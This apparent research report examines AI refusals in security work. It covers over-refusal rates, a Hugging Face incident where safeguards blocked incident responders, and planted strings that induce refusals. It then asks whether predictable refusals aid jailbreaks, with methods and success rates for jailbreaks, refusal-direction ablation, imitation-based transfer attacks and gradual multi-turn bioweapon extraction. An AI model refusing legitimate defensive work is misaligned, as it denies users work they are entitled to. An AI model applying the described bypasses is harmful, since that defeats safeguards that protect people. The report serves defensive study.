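Defenders and attackers use the same vocabulary. The models refused requests containing words like "exploit" or "payload" 2.72 times as often as other requests. They also refused more often when the user said the work was authorised.

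| Request | Refused |
|---|---|
| Contains attack vocabulary | 30.5% |
| Contains no attack vocabulary | 11.2% |
| States that the work is authorised | 21.8% |
| Does not state this | 11.6% |
| Contains attack vocabulary and states authorisation | 50.0% |
| Contains attack vocabulary without stating authorisation | 28.7% |

Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to distrust claims of permission because people also use them in jailbreaks. Their best evidence is a test in which they reworded the refused prompts to remove such claims. The refusal rate on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, so the claims themselves seem to have caused some of the refusals.

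The most striking figure, the 50.0% refusal rate, is also the weakest because it represents only about five refusals. The overall rate of 12.2% is a weighted average of 30.5% for prompts with attack vocabulary and 11.2% for the rest, so only about 5% of the prompts, or roughly 120, contained that vocabulary. By the same reasoning, only about ten of those also stated that the work was authorised.

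Most of the refused requests contained none of the listed words, so the vocabulary can explain only a small part of the refusals. About 120 prompts did contain listed words, and at a refusal rate of 30.5% they account for about 37 refusals, or one in eight of the total.

Campbell and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They trained classifiers to predict which requests the models would refuse. A classifier based only on whether a prompt contained attack vocabulary or a claim of permission had an AUROC of 0.572, close to chance. One based on a numerical representation of the prompt's overall meaning reached 0.827. The models apparently reacted to a general resemblance to harmful requests, a broader trigger than the links to single words that Kim and Kim found in models trained on stock apologies.

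Nobody planted anything in these prompts to trigger refusals, but the refusals show what an attacker could exploit. If a defender's ordinary description of an attack can trigger a refusal, material relevant to the investigation might work better for an attacker than a decoy about nuclear weapons, which a model can recognize as irrelevant and ignore.

### A refusal during a real attack

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, ran into this problem in July 2026 while investigating a break-in. Cisco Talos' *The Safety Penalty* attributes the break-in to an unreleased OpenAI model that escaped from a test environment.

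Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that its staff first tried to analyse the logs with leading commercial models. This meant sending them large amounts of real attack commands and code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The company says this happened because the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

Hugging Face's staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and finished a job in hours that would usually take days. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) reports that Hugging Face did not name the American model it had tried first.

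The case is better evidence of real harm than the malware comments, because the safeguards did stop legitimate work during an attack. But the obstruction was accidental, since nothing suggests the intruder chose its commands to trigger a refusal. The disclosure also attributes the obstruction to the providers' safeguards in general, which could mean a separate filter, a trained refusal or both. A provider may be able to switch off a filter for approved customers more easily than a refusal the model learned in training.

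Cisco Talos argues that such safeguards favour attackers, who can choose models that don't refuse, while defenders often depend on a few commercial services. This is a fair point about skilled attackers who can run their own models. But the safeguards may still stop less capable people, and none of these sources measures how many attacks they prevent.

### The string that stopped Claude

A predictable refusal doesn't have to come from training. Anthropic's developer documentation included a test string that made Claude's service return a refusal. The string let developers check that their applications could handle refusals from Claude without writing a harmful request.

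Some website owners also put the string in their pages so that Claude would stop when it read them, which kept AI from summarising or copying their text. Anthropic has since patched this behaviour, according to reports in May 2026.

This worked as an induced refusal, because a third party, the site owner, used a string that stopped Claude from working for its user. The string was also more predictable than any weapons comment. But it is not evidence of what safety training does to a model, because Anthropic deliberately built in the response and published the trigger. It was also easier to fix than a trained tendency to refuse, which has no single trigger to remove. A company can change how its service handles one known string.

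The case also shows that the motive can be defensible. A site owner who objects to AI companies using their work has a better reason than someone hiding malware, though both interfere with a user's tool without the user's consent.

### Keeping outside text separate

The most direct defence is to keep a model from confusing the material it is examining with its instructions. Fetterman recommends that a system treat text inside a malware sample as evidence and never as an instruction. For example, the software can mark where the file begins and ends, and tell the model to treat any request inside the file as material to analyse.

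This separation helps, but it isn't guaranteed to work. ESET points out that current language models have no dependable boundary between trusted instructions and untrusted content, since both reach the model as text. Separation also doesn't prevent refusals that the content itself triggers. The safeguards blocked Hugging Face's logs even though the logs were clearly material for analysis.

Removing comments before the model reads the file would defeat the simplest decoys without changing what the program does. An attacker could then move the text into variable names or code that never runs, as Rao and colleagues did. Comments can also contain useful evidence, so it might be better for the model to analyse the code without them and for a separate tool to examine them.

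The decoy may even make malware easier to find. Fetterman notes that planted text has to be readable to work on a model, so other software can always search for it. Ordinary programs rarely contain requests for help with nuclear weapons, so finding one is a good reason to inspect the program more closely.

### Treating a refusal as a failed check

The most important safeguard is in the software around the model. If a scanner uses a model to check whether a file is malicious and the model refuses, the refusal gives no information about the file. A badly designed scanner might record that the model reported no malware and let the file through. BugsToday advises treating a refusal as a reason to investigate further, and ESET gives the same advice when the model returns nothing.

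Suppose 1,000 malicious files each contain a decoy, and the model refuses to examine 300 of them but catches 90% of the other 700. It then catches 630 of the 1,000 files, or 63%.

| What the scanner does after a refusal | Missed after a refusal | Missed by the model | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the file as clean | 300 | 70 | 370 |
| Sends it to a second check that catches 80% | 60 | 70 | 130 |

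The model and its refusal rate are the same in both rows. Most of the attacker's gain in the first row comes from the scanner's mistake.

Attackers can also exploit the time that further checks take. ESET warns that they could slow the response by steering AI systems towards steps that need human review. Someone could fill harmless files with refusal triggers to overwhelm reviewers with false alarms. Cisco Talos' *Sorry, I can't help with that* accepts that refusals should go to a person, but adds that the delay may give an intruder time to finish. It makes sense to run a quick automatic check first and send reviewers only the files that remain uncertain.

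The second check should work differently from the first. The analysis that Schneier quotes lists several methods that a decoy comment doesn't affect. Two of them, searching code for known malicious patterns and watching what a program does when it runs, can't trigger a refusal because they don't use a language model.

A second language model can also help, but it may refuse the same requests as the first. In Guzmán Lorenzo's tests without tools, both Claude models refused the readable malware-like functions in every run, so switching from one to the other would not have helped. Cisco Talos suggests software that detects refusals and sends the refused requests to a less restricted model that the organisation controls. The organisation then has to maintain two systems, and a smaller backup model may be worse at the analysis.

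This arrangement also requires the software to recognise refusals reliably. Searching for stock apologies would miss hedges, as well as many refusals from newer models, which have largely stopped apologising. A separate refusal flag from the provider is more dependable, but it covers only the refusals the provider detects. To catch the rest, the software can require a definite verdict in a fixed format and treat anything else as a failed check, including a long answer that never states whether the file is safe.

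## Whether regular refusals make safeguards easier to defeat

Predictable refusals let attackers block a model's help, and it is natural to suspect that they make jailbreaks easier as well. The case for making refusals less regular rests on four premises:

1. Safety training makes refusals regular.
2. Attackers can learn the regularities cheaply.
3. Attackers who know them succeed more often than they would anyway.
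4. Removing the regularities would make attacks succeed less often without opening another weakness.

Premise 1 has good support. In Kim and Kim's experiments, adding one stock apology to the safety examples made a model's opening words far more predictable. Labunets traced a small model's refusal direction partly to its refusal examples.

Premise 3 is easy to confuse with the weaker claim that attacks using a regularity work. It is a claim about a difference:

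gain = P(success using the regularity) − P(success with the same effort but without it)

If attackers who exploit stock phrases succeed 60% of the time and would otherwise succeed 55% of the time, exploiting the phrases raises their success rate by five percentage points.

### What attackers can learn, and what it costs

An attacker can easily learn how a model words its refusals, since a few hundred prompts are enough to show its most common openings. Finding the refusal direction with Arditi and colleagues' method also takes only a few hundred instructions, but the attacker must have the model's weights. Premise 2 therefore holds for wording in models generally, but for activations only in open-weight models.

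The nonprofit FAR.AI estimated the cost of a working attack in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Researchers broke known jailbreaks into parts, recombined them automatically and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four leading models. They counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemistry or computer security.

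Finding a universal jailbreak, an attack that worked across every field, cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost over $14,000.

These are prices for finding an attack by trial and error, which doesn't require knowing how the model refuses. If anything, the low prices are evidence against premise 3, because someone who can break a model for $58 with techniques from public forums has little reason to study its refusals first.

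However, FAR.AI also reports that expert attackers, who learn from what works, could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks for some models. Learning about the target evidently helps, but experts might learn which disguises a filter misses or which subjects the developer neglected, and neither has much to do with regular refusals.

### Competing goals and limited coverage

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) offers the main rival explanation of jailbreaks, which has two parts and doesn't depend on refusals being regular.

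Attackers can exploit competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt in which refusing means failing at one of the first two. Attackers can also exploit mismatched generalisation, or limited coverage. Pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand requests in forms that its safety examples never included.

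Wei and colleagues used these ideas to design attacks, tested them on 32 harmful prompts from the developers' safety testing, and labelled every reply by hand. The models are now very old, but the experiment is still useful because it included controls.

| Method | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 0% |
| Ask for an agreeable opening | 22% | 0% |
| Ask for a neutral greeting instead | 6% | 0% |
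| Forbid common refusal phrases | 25% | 16% |
| Reverse those rules | 0% | 0% |
| Encode the request and the reply | 34% | 38% |
| Surround the request with unrelated ones | 44% | 47% |
| Combine encoding, an agreeable opening and forbidden phrases | 56% | 66% |

Forbidding common refusal phrases is the most direct use of a refusal template in this table. It worked on eight of the 32 prompts with GPT-4 and five with Claude, while the reversed rules worked on none, so knowing the usual phrases helped, at least compared with a plain request.

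But premise 3 requires a comparison with other attacks. Encoding the request worked more often, and it uses no knowledge of how a model refuses. Adding the agreeable opening and the forbidden phrases to encoding raised successes from 11 to 18 with GPT-4 and from 12 to 21 with Claude. This is the best evidence here for a real gain, but it doesn't separate the effect of the phrases from that of the opening.

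A persistent attacker might gain less. Someone who tried every method on each prompt would have succeeded on all 32 with both models. To find out how much the refusal phrases help such an attacker, researchers would need to repeat the test without the methods that use those phrases.

Limited coverage explains other results better. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weakest model tested, gave harmful answers to only 3% of the encoded requests, mostly because it couldn't understand them. GPT-4 understood them and was more vulnerable as a result. Wei and colleagues conclude that safeguards have to be as capable as the model they protect, because a simple filter will miss harmful requests that it can't decode.

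Claude v1.3 had apparently been trained against harmful role play. Of four popular role-play jailbreaks taken from a public website, three worked on GPT-4 at least half the time. On Claude, three of the four never worked, and the other worked 9% of the time. Claude even refused a harmless request presented in the same way. But this training did not protect it from jailbreaks that used encoding or distraction.

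### What each explanation predicts

The table compares the two explanations with these results and with some from earlier sections.

| Finding | Regular refusals are the weakness | Goals compete or coverage is limited |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidding refusal phrases helps attackers | Predicted | Predicted, because following instructions competes with refusing |
| Models continue a harmful opening | Predicted | Predicted, because plausible continuation competes with refusing |
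| Encoding works better on the more capable model | Not predicted | Predicted |
| Training against role play leaves other attacks working | Not predicted | Predicted |
| Removing the stock apology from training barely changes jailbreak rates | Counts against it | Compatible |
| Removing one direction from the activations stops most refusals | Predicted | Not predicted |

Competing goals and limited coverage explain more of what attackers achieve with text alone than regularity does. Regularity matters most for attacks on activations. The fifth row, from Kim and Kim's experiments, comes closest to directly testing premise 3 for wording, but it doesn't cover attacks that supply the start of the reply.

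The two explanations overlap. An instruction to avoid certain phrases exploits the model's tendency to follow instructions, but the attacker can only write it because refusals use predictable phrases. A narrow set of safety training examples could produce stock refusals and gaps in coverage. In that case, the models with the most regular refusals might be the easiest to jailbreak even if the regularity itself didn't help attackers.

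Limited coverage is also hard to test as an explanation, because almost any successful jailbreak can be described afterwards as something the safety training didn't cover, and outsiders seldom have the training data to check. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) proposes a more specific hypothesis, that techniques a model resists separately can succeed in combination. The paper presents its combined attacks as support for limited coverage, but combining techniques can also intensify the conflict between goals. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the reasons safeguards fail as insufficiently understood.

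### Why attacks transfer between models

If jailbreaks exploited a model's particular style of refusing, they should transfer best between models that refuse in similar ways. Shared training data or shared ways of representing text could also explain transfer.

The study by Angell and colleagues mentioned earlier is the most informative on this point. They applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests, producing 10,329 prompts, and collected ten replies to each prompt from each of 20 open-weight models. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much harmful help it gave. They measured a jailbreak's strength on a model by its average score over the ten replies, and counted it as successful on another model if at least one reply from that model scored 0.5 or higher.

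To measure how similarly two models represent text, the researchers used 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 others whose activations were closest to it in each model. They then compared the two sets of links between prompts, G and G′:

similarity = |G ∩ G′| / |G ∪ G′|

The similarity is the number of links the models share divided by the number that appear in either. If half of each model's links also appeared in the other's, the similarity would be 50/150, or about 0.33.

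The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No very similar pair had weak transfer, although some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer. The pattern was clearer among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

The measure uses only harmless prompts, so it doesn't directly reflect how the models refuse. But models from one family tend to share training data, design and refusal style as well as representations, so the correlation can't show which of these matters.

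An experiment helps to separate them. For three pairs of models from different families, Angell and colleagues trained one model to imitate the other's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. To keep the imitator safe, they included refusals in the training data that it had written beforehand. It never saw the other model's replies to harmful requests.

The two models' representations became more similar, and jailbreaks that worked on the imitator transferred better to the model it had imitated. This was true of both existing jailbreaks and new ones optimised against the imitator. Transfer can therefore increase without the imitator copying refusals of harmful requests, which is evidence against refusal style being a necessary cause. Refusal style could still contribute, because none of these tests varied it separately.

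Angell and colleagues argue that jailbreaks exploit a deeper flaw in how models represent text, in addition to gaps in safety training. Their results fit that view, but similar models could also have similar gaps in their safety training. The experiment does not separate the effects of training data from those of representations, because the new data changed both.

An attacker can collect a closed model's ordinary answers, train an open model to imitate them, and practise attacks on the imitation. For a closed model, this matters more than the wording of its refusals, and varying the refusals would not prevent it.

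### Training a model to rebuild refusal

Premise 4 is the most useful to developers because it concerns a remedy. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested one such remedy, DeepRefusal, in *Beyond Surface Alignment*. It repeatedly disables the refusal direction during training so that the model has to learn to refuse without it.

They first calculated a single refusal direction r̂ using Arditi and colleagues' method and kept it fixed. During training, they changed the activations x at each layer and position to

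x′ = x − Q · M · (r̂ · x) r̂

Q is 1 if the random draw selects that layer and 0 otherwise, and M is the equivalent for a position within the layer. Each is 1 with probability p. The best value was p = 0.5, which removes the direction from about a quarter of the layer and position combinations. The model still had to refuse harmful requests. Some examples also began with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, much like the recovery training that Qi and colleagues devised.

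The training data had 2,000 harmful examples, 4,000 harmless ones and 500 intended to limit over-refusal. Training took about 45 minutes on one graphics processor. The researchers also left out each of the two main components in turn, which makes it possible to separate their effects. These are the attack success rates for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3:

| Attack | Original model | Ordinary refusal training | Harmful openings only | Random ablation only | Both |
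|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request disguised as code | 87.1% | 58.8% | 46.7% | 5.2% | 0.2% |
| Optimised text added to the prompt | 24.0% | 62.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 2.0% |
| Refusal direction removed | 92.5% | 83.5% | 77.7% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Harmful opening supplied | 86.8% | 82.7% | 3.0% | 83.7% | 0.4% |

Random ablation almost completely stopped the attack on the refusal direction but gave no protection against a harmful opening. Training on harmful openings did the reverse, so the two weaknesses are largely separate. Only the two methods together stopped the attack that used optimised text, though the researchers tested that attack on just 100 requests.

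The result for requests disguised as code is the most relevant to premise 4 because the training included no such attacks. Making refusal depend less on one direction seems to have helped against an attack that uses only text.

The method worked less well on some other models. After retraining, Mistral 7B still answered 73.5% of the requests disguised as code, down from 86.5%. Removing the refusal direction from the retrained Llama 2 still worked 36.9% of the time, down from 90.4%. On Llama 3, removing the direction still succeeded more than 75% of the time when the researchers used a different direction for each layer or recalculated the direction during training.

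The training also had drawbacks. Llama 3 refused 20.0% of a set of harmless requests when trained with harmful openings but no random ablation, 28.5% at p = 0.5, and 49.5% with ablation at every layer and position. Its score on MT-bench, a test of conversation and instruction following, fell from 6.89 to 5.94, although ordinary refusal training alone lowered it to 6.27. General knowledge barely changed, and the score on school mathematics fell from 75.4 to 72.4.

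A defence can also look stronger than it is if the attacker doesn't adapt. Xie and colleagues tested an older defence called Circuit Breaker, which trains a model to disrupt its own harmful activations. Removing the refusal direction from the defended Llama 3 worked 1.2% of the time when the direction was calculated from that model, but 48.0% of the time when it was calculated from the original Llama 3. The defence had apparently made the direction harder to find without removing the model's dependence on it. Against Llama 3 defended with DeepRefusal, the same two attacks worked 0.2% and 0.4% of the time.

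The researchers also tried other ways of calculating the direction. But a fully adaptive attacker would study the retrained model and search for whatever now produces its refusals. Anyone with the weights could also train the model further on harmful examples, an attack the paper leaves out of scope.

DeepRefusal supports a narrower claim than premise 4. Its training gave the model a backup for the original refusal mechanism, so the model can refuse without its old refusal direction. This helped it refuse harmful requests more reliably, but nothing in the training made its refusals harder to predict, and it may well have used the same stock phrases.

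### Models without refusals

Safety training can hardly make harmful answers easier to get than they would be without it, since a model without safety training needs no jailbreak. But few developers of commercial models are deciding whether to use safety training at all. Most are choosing between forms of it, so the useful comparison is between two safety-trained models that differ in how they refuse. Kim and Kim's experiments and DeepRefusal both make that comparison.

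The objection also applies only to jailbreaks. Attackers who induce refusals exploit a weakness that a model without refusals wouldn't have.

Models without refusals are easy to get, because people publish open-weight models with the refusal direction removed. *Beyond Refusal* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared such models with the originals on legitimate security work. The main pair was the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 and a public version with its refusals removed.

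The largest difference appeared when the models had to write patches for security flaws in Java programs:

| Stage | Original Gemma | Refusals removed |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a usable patch | 29.9% | 67.8% |
| Patch could be applied to the program | 24.9% | 65.0% |
| Patched program compiled | 9.0% | 32.8% |

Most of the gap arose at the first stage. When a patch could be applied, the program compiled about 50% of the time for the modified model and 36% for the original, a much smaller difference. A program that compiles may still contain the flaw.

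The original Gemma still did better than the version with refusals removed on some simpler tasks, such as deciding whether code contained a flaw, especially when the request used neutral language. Its advantage shrank or disappeared when the prompt mentioned authorisation or used security terms. On most tasks other than patching, both versions usually gave a usable answer, so outright refusal wasn't the main cause of the differences.

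In a second pair of models, based on Qwen, removing refusals raised the accuracy of the model's first guess at the faulty line from 4.10% to 6.95%. Both versions did poorly at this task.

The study shows that a model can keep much of its ability without its refusals, and can be more useful for some defensive work. It doesn't measure how much safety training itself reduces ability or usefulness. Li, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate alignment, since removing refusals can change other behaviour too. An attacker who can do the job with a model that has no refusals doesn't need a jailbreak, so regular refusals matter mainly when the attacker wants a stronger closed model.

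### How well current safeguards hold

Recent models refuse most plainly worded harmful requests. In Galisai, Cifani and colleagues' *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (2026), such requests succeeded 3.84% of the time before the researchers rewrote them in other styles. Useful tests of robustness must therefore include disguised requests.

Artificial Analysis introduced its Safety Index in *Toward a safer future* on 1 December 2026. The index combines four public tests with a new one that uses common jailbreak techniques. It counts both refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones, so a model can't get the top score by refusing everything. It covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns.

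Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services and open-weight models without separate safety filters. These are realistic conditions for an attacker. But such a score can't show whether regular refusals weaken a model unless it counts blocks by the service separately from refusals by the model.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. The attempts include both single prompts and longer conversations. These are its figures for three models it reported on in November 2026:

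| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

In a public competition that Gray Swan ran the same month, the rates for 24 models ranged from 0.3% to 11.4% per attempt.

Low rates can still add up. If every attempt had an independent chance s of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

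1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

At 1.4%, fifty attempts would succeed at least once about 51% of the time. At 5.7%, the figure would be about 95%.

Real attempts are not independent, however, because a model tends to treat the same request the same way each time. 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a test by the evaluation company Arena that shows this. Arena took 735 harmful requests from real conversations and gave each one five times to each of 15 open-weight models that could use software tools.

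The most compliant model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, carried out the request in 44.2% of runs. If runs were independent and each had that chance of success, at least one of five would succeed for 95% of requests. The actual figure was 68.3%, so the model must have complied with some requests nearly every time and seldom or never with others. Across all 15 models, the average share of requests carried out at least once rose from about 15% with one run to 28.8% with five.

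The models' first move also strongly predicted the outcome. They carried out the request in 26.9% of runs that began with a tool call, but in only 2.1% of those that began with text. The opening words of a chat reply matter in a similar way, although the models may have been more likely to start with text when a request was obviously harmful. In 29.5% of cases, a model refused only after it had used a tool.

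Attackers can do better by changing their approach than by repeating themselves. Constantin (2026) reports in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* that Cisco's researchers got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns by steering the conversation gradually. The highest success rate was 88%. The method depends on making each step seem acceptable, and attackers don't need to know how the model words a refusal.

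## Uniform or varied safety behaviour

Attackers seem to gain only a little from knowing how a model words its refusals, but developers still have to decide how uniform its safety behaviour should be. They must choose separately whether the model makes the same decision whenever people ask for the same thing, whether it refuses in the same words each time, and whether it refuses through the same mechanism as many other models.

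### Decisions, wording and mechanisms

A model can word its refusals the same way each time and still be inconsistent about what it refuses. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's o3 model twice for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material, once in neutral language and once in more suspicious-sounding language. o3 answered the first request in full and refused the second with a stock apology.

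Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ALTSTEER*, changed the wording while trying to keep the decision. Their method checks whether a prompt's activations line up with the refusal direction. If they do, it steers the model along that direction and along a second one, which the researchers found by comparing explained refusals with bare ones. The two strengths change as the model writes:

refusal strength = a(1 − √(i/T))

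explanation strength = b(1 + √(i/T))

Here, i is the number of tokens written so far, T is the maximum length, and a and b are the starting strengths. A quarter of the way through, the push towards refusing has halved and the push towards explaining has grown by half. The model therefore first declines, then gives reasons and safe alternatives. In tests on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, this produced more constructive refusals and preserved performance on harmless tasks. The wording became more varied, although the decision still depended on a single internal signal.

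The refusal mechanism can also change without the wording changing. DeepRefusal trained a model to refuse without its original refusal direction, and that training did not require new wording. Conversely, several companies could put the same filter in front of models that word their own refusals differently.

### The case for uniformity

Consistent decisions let people plan. A company building a product on a model can test a type of request and expect the same treatment later. *Building Diverse Computer Systems* (Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley, 1997) argues for more variety in software but acknowledges that identical systems behave consistently and are easier to debug, distribute and maintain.

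A shared mechanism helps auditors. People publish many modified versions of open-weight models, and testing each one with harmful requests takes time. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAS*, propose a shortcut called the Refusal Alignment Score. They compute refusal directions from a family's official model, then measure how closely a modified version's activations line up with them on 22 harmful prompts, half of them jailbreaks. The score is

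RAS = 100 / (1 + exp[5(d − 0.75)])

where d is the drop in alignment from the official model, adjusted using other versions whose safety the researchers have already tested.

Across 18 modified versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, the score correlated at 0.934 with safety in ordinary tests and ranked 83% of pairs correctly. Scoring five versions was 3.2 to 80.5 times as fast as testing their replies, not counting the time needed to choose layers by hand or test the models used for the adjustment.

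The score measures only how a model compares with its official version. That version has d = 0, so it always scores 97.7, however unsafe it is. The official Gemma model complied with 23.0% of the harmful test requests, while another Gemma version with lower raw alignment complied with only 7.6%. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend using the score to decide which models to test first, and warn against reading it as a probability of safety. An auditor who relied on it alone might also penalise a model like DeepRefusal's for refusing in a new way.

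The remaining argument comes from cryptography. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy steals it. Only the key, which users can change, has to stay secret. Petitcolas (2023) argues more generally in *Kerckhoffs' Principle* that every secret is a possible point of failure, so a system should have few secrets and they should be easy to replace.

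For a language model, this means that refusals should hold even when attackers know how they are worded and how the developer produced them. The principle allows refusals to vary, but it counts against any defence that works only while attackers can't predict the model.

Secrecy can still help as an extra layer. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, accept that a well-protected system may be harder to attack if its owner also hides how it works. They object to making secrecy the main protection, because this creates false confidence and keeps out people who would report flaws.

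Park and Park (2026) model part of this argument mathematically in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*. In their model, good and bad hackers choose which systems to examine, and closed systems cost more to examine than open ones. Good hackers get the flaws they find fixed, while bad hackers exploit them. Suppose examining a closed system costs 5, and finding a flaw is worth 4 to a good hacker and 20 to a bad one. Then only the bad hacker has a reason to look. Park and Park prove that, with enough hackers, bad ones are more likely to be first to find a flaw in a closed system than in an open one.

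The proof assumes that bad hackers usually gain more from a flaw, that at least some good hackers can examine open systems at no cost, and that owners can fix reported flaws. Developers can often patch ordinary software, but a jailbreak may exploit a general tendency, such as following instructions, that they can't simply remove. The result therefore supports openness about safeguards more clearly than it supports uniform refusals.

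### The case for variety

Forrest and colleagues compared computers to animal populations with little genetic diversity, in which one disease can spread widely. Someone who finds a way into one computer can probably use it on every computer with the same configuration. They advised developers to "avoid unnecessary consistency" by randomising whatever the specification leaves open, while ensuring that programs still do what users expect.

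They demonstrated this by modifying a compiler, the software that translates source code into machine instructions, so that it added random amounts of unused space to a program's memory. This stopped a known attack on a Linux printing program, because the attacker needed to know the exact distance between two places in memory. Two programs they timed ran at almost the same speed as before.

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) applied the argument to Microsoft Windows, which made up 94% of consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. Worms spread quickly because nearly every machine they reached had the same flaws. Geer and colleagues pointed out that backup systems protect against random breakdowns, but that only a different kind of system helps against an attack that works on the backups too.

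A single vendor can introduce variety into its own software. According to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006), Microsoft announced that it would scramble code in Windows Vista to make it more resistant to viruses and worms.

To illustrate the effect of variety, suppose five systems each have a 20% chance of containing a flaw, and an attacker will find any flaw that exists. In the middle column, all five systems have a 10% chance of sharing a flaw, and each also has an 11.1% chance of a flaw of its own.

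| | One shared flaw | Some shared, some separate | Independent flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five fail | 20% | 10% | 0.032% |
| At least one fails | 20% | 50% | 67% |
| Expected number of failures | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If five models each have a 20% chance of failing and their flaws are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, and the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Real models probably fall between fully independent and fully shared flaws, since jailbreaks transfer between some models but not others.

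Whether variety helps depends on what the attacker wants. Someone trying to stop every AI malware scanner at once would find it much harder if the scanners varied. But someone who wants dangerous information needs only one model to provide it, so variety raises their chance of success from 20% to 67%. The argument against monoculture is therefore stronger for attacks on availability than for jailbreaks.

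Critics of the 2003 report argued that alternatives to Windows had flaws too, and would attract more attackers if they became popular. InternetNews' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing* quotes one critic who noted that 16 of 29 security advisories in one year involved Linux or open-source products. This is compatible with the example, in which variety spreads the failures out without reducing their expected number.

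Variety can help against jailbreaks if one service combines several systems. *N-Variant Systems* describes running different versions of a program together, so an attack succeeds only if it exploits one version without making any of the others behave abnormally. This works even if the attacker knows every version, as Kerckhoffs's principle requires.

A comparable AI service could send each request to five models and answer only if none refused. If the models' flaws were independent, a jailbreak would succeed 0.032% of the time in the example. But if each model wrongly refused 5% of harmless requests, independently of the others, the service would refuse 23% of them. The service would also have to cover the cost of running five models.

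The wider concern about lost variety is cultural. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) describes post-training as a deliberate attempt to make behaviour uniformly safe, with the side effect of making other behaviour uniform too. When asked for a love story about a nurse, Claude 3.5 Haiku by default wrote about a woman in a heterosexual relationship. This is a reason to want more varied stories, and a developer could pursue that without making refusals less consistent.

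### What the available designs change

| Design | Decision | Wording | Mechanism shared across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-completions | Depends more on the danger of the answer | Fewer stock refusals | Not a target |
| Varied safety data | Not a target | More varied | Not a target |
| Training against an adapting opponent | More consistent when attackers reword a request | Not a target | Not a target |
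| Randomised replies | Less consistent if developers randomise it | More varied | Not a target |
| Separate classifier with a refusal code | Moves partly to the classifier | Fixed code, changeable explanation | More uniform if models share a classifier |

None of these designs deliberately makes different companies' models fail in different ways, which is what the monoculture argument calls for.

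### Safe-completions

OpenAI introduced safe-completions with GPT-5. Fine-tuning teaches the model three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer without dangerous detail, and a refusal with a reason and safe alternatives. In reinforcement learning, each reply then earns the reward

r = h × s

where h is its helpfulness and s its safety, both from 0 to 1. A refusal can score well on helpfulness if it explains itself and offers something useful. These scores are invented:

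| Reply to a risky request | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dangerous instructions | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Stock apology | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Safe general guidance | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Detailed answer with a minor violation | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

The formula discourages both dangerous answers and empty apologies, but it can also favour a slightly unsafe answer over a completely safe one, as the last row shows.

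Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion training by comparing two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion version was safer on ambiguous prompts and about as safe on malicious ones. Its safe replies to malicious prompts were also more helpful, by over one point on a four-point scale.

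Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared the two models' replies to 2,000 prompts. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model's 30% of the time; the rest were ties.

The controlled comparison is good evidence that developers can replace many stock refusals without making models less safe overall. It is weaker evidence about jailbreaks, because the test prompts came from ordinary use, not from attackers adapting to each model.

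Safety also fell slightly on malicious requests about illegal activity. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably less severe, and unsafe replies from safe-completion models were generally less harmful. Safe completion makes auditing harder, because an auditor has to judge whether each partial answer reveals too much instead of just counting refusals.

### Varied data and an adapting opponent

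Changing the training examples is a more direct way to vary wording. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that safety classifiers trained on uniform refusals can rely on wording instead of content, and that varied data reduces this.

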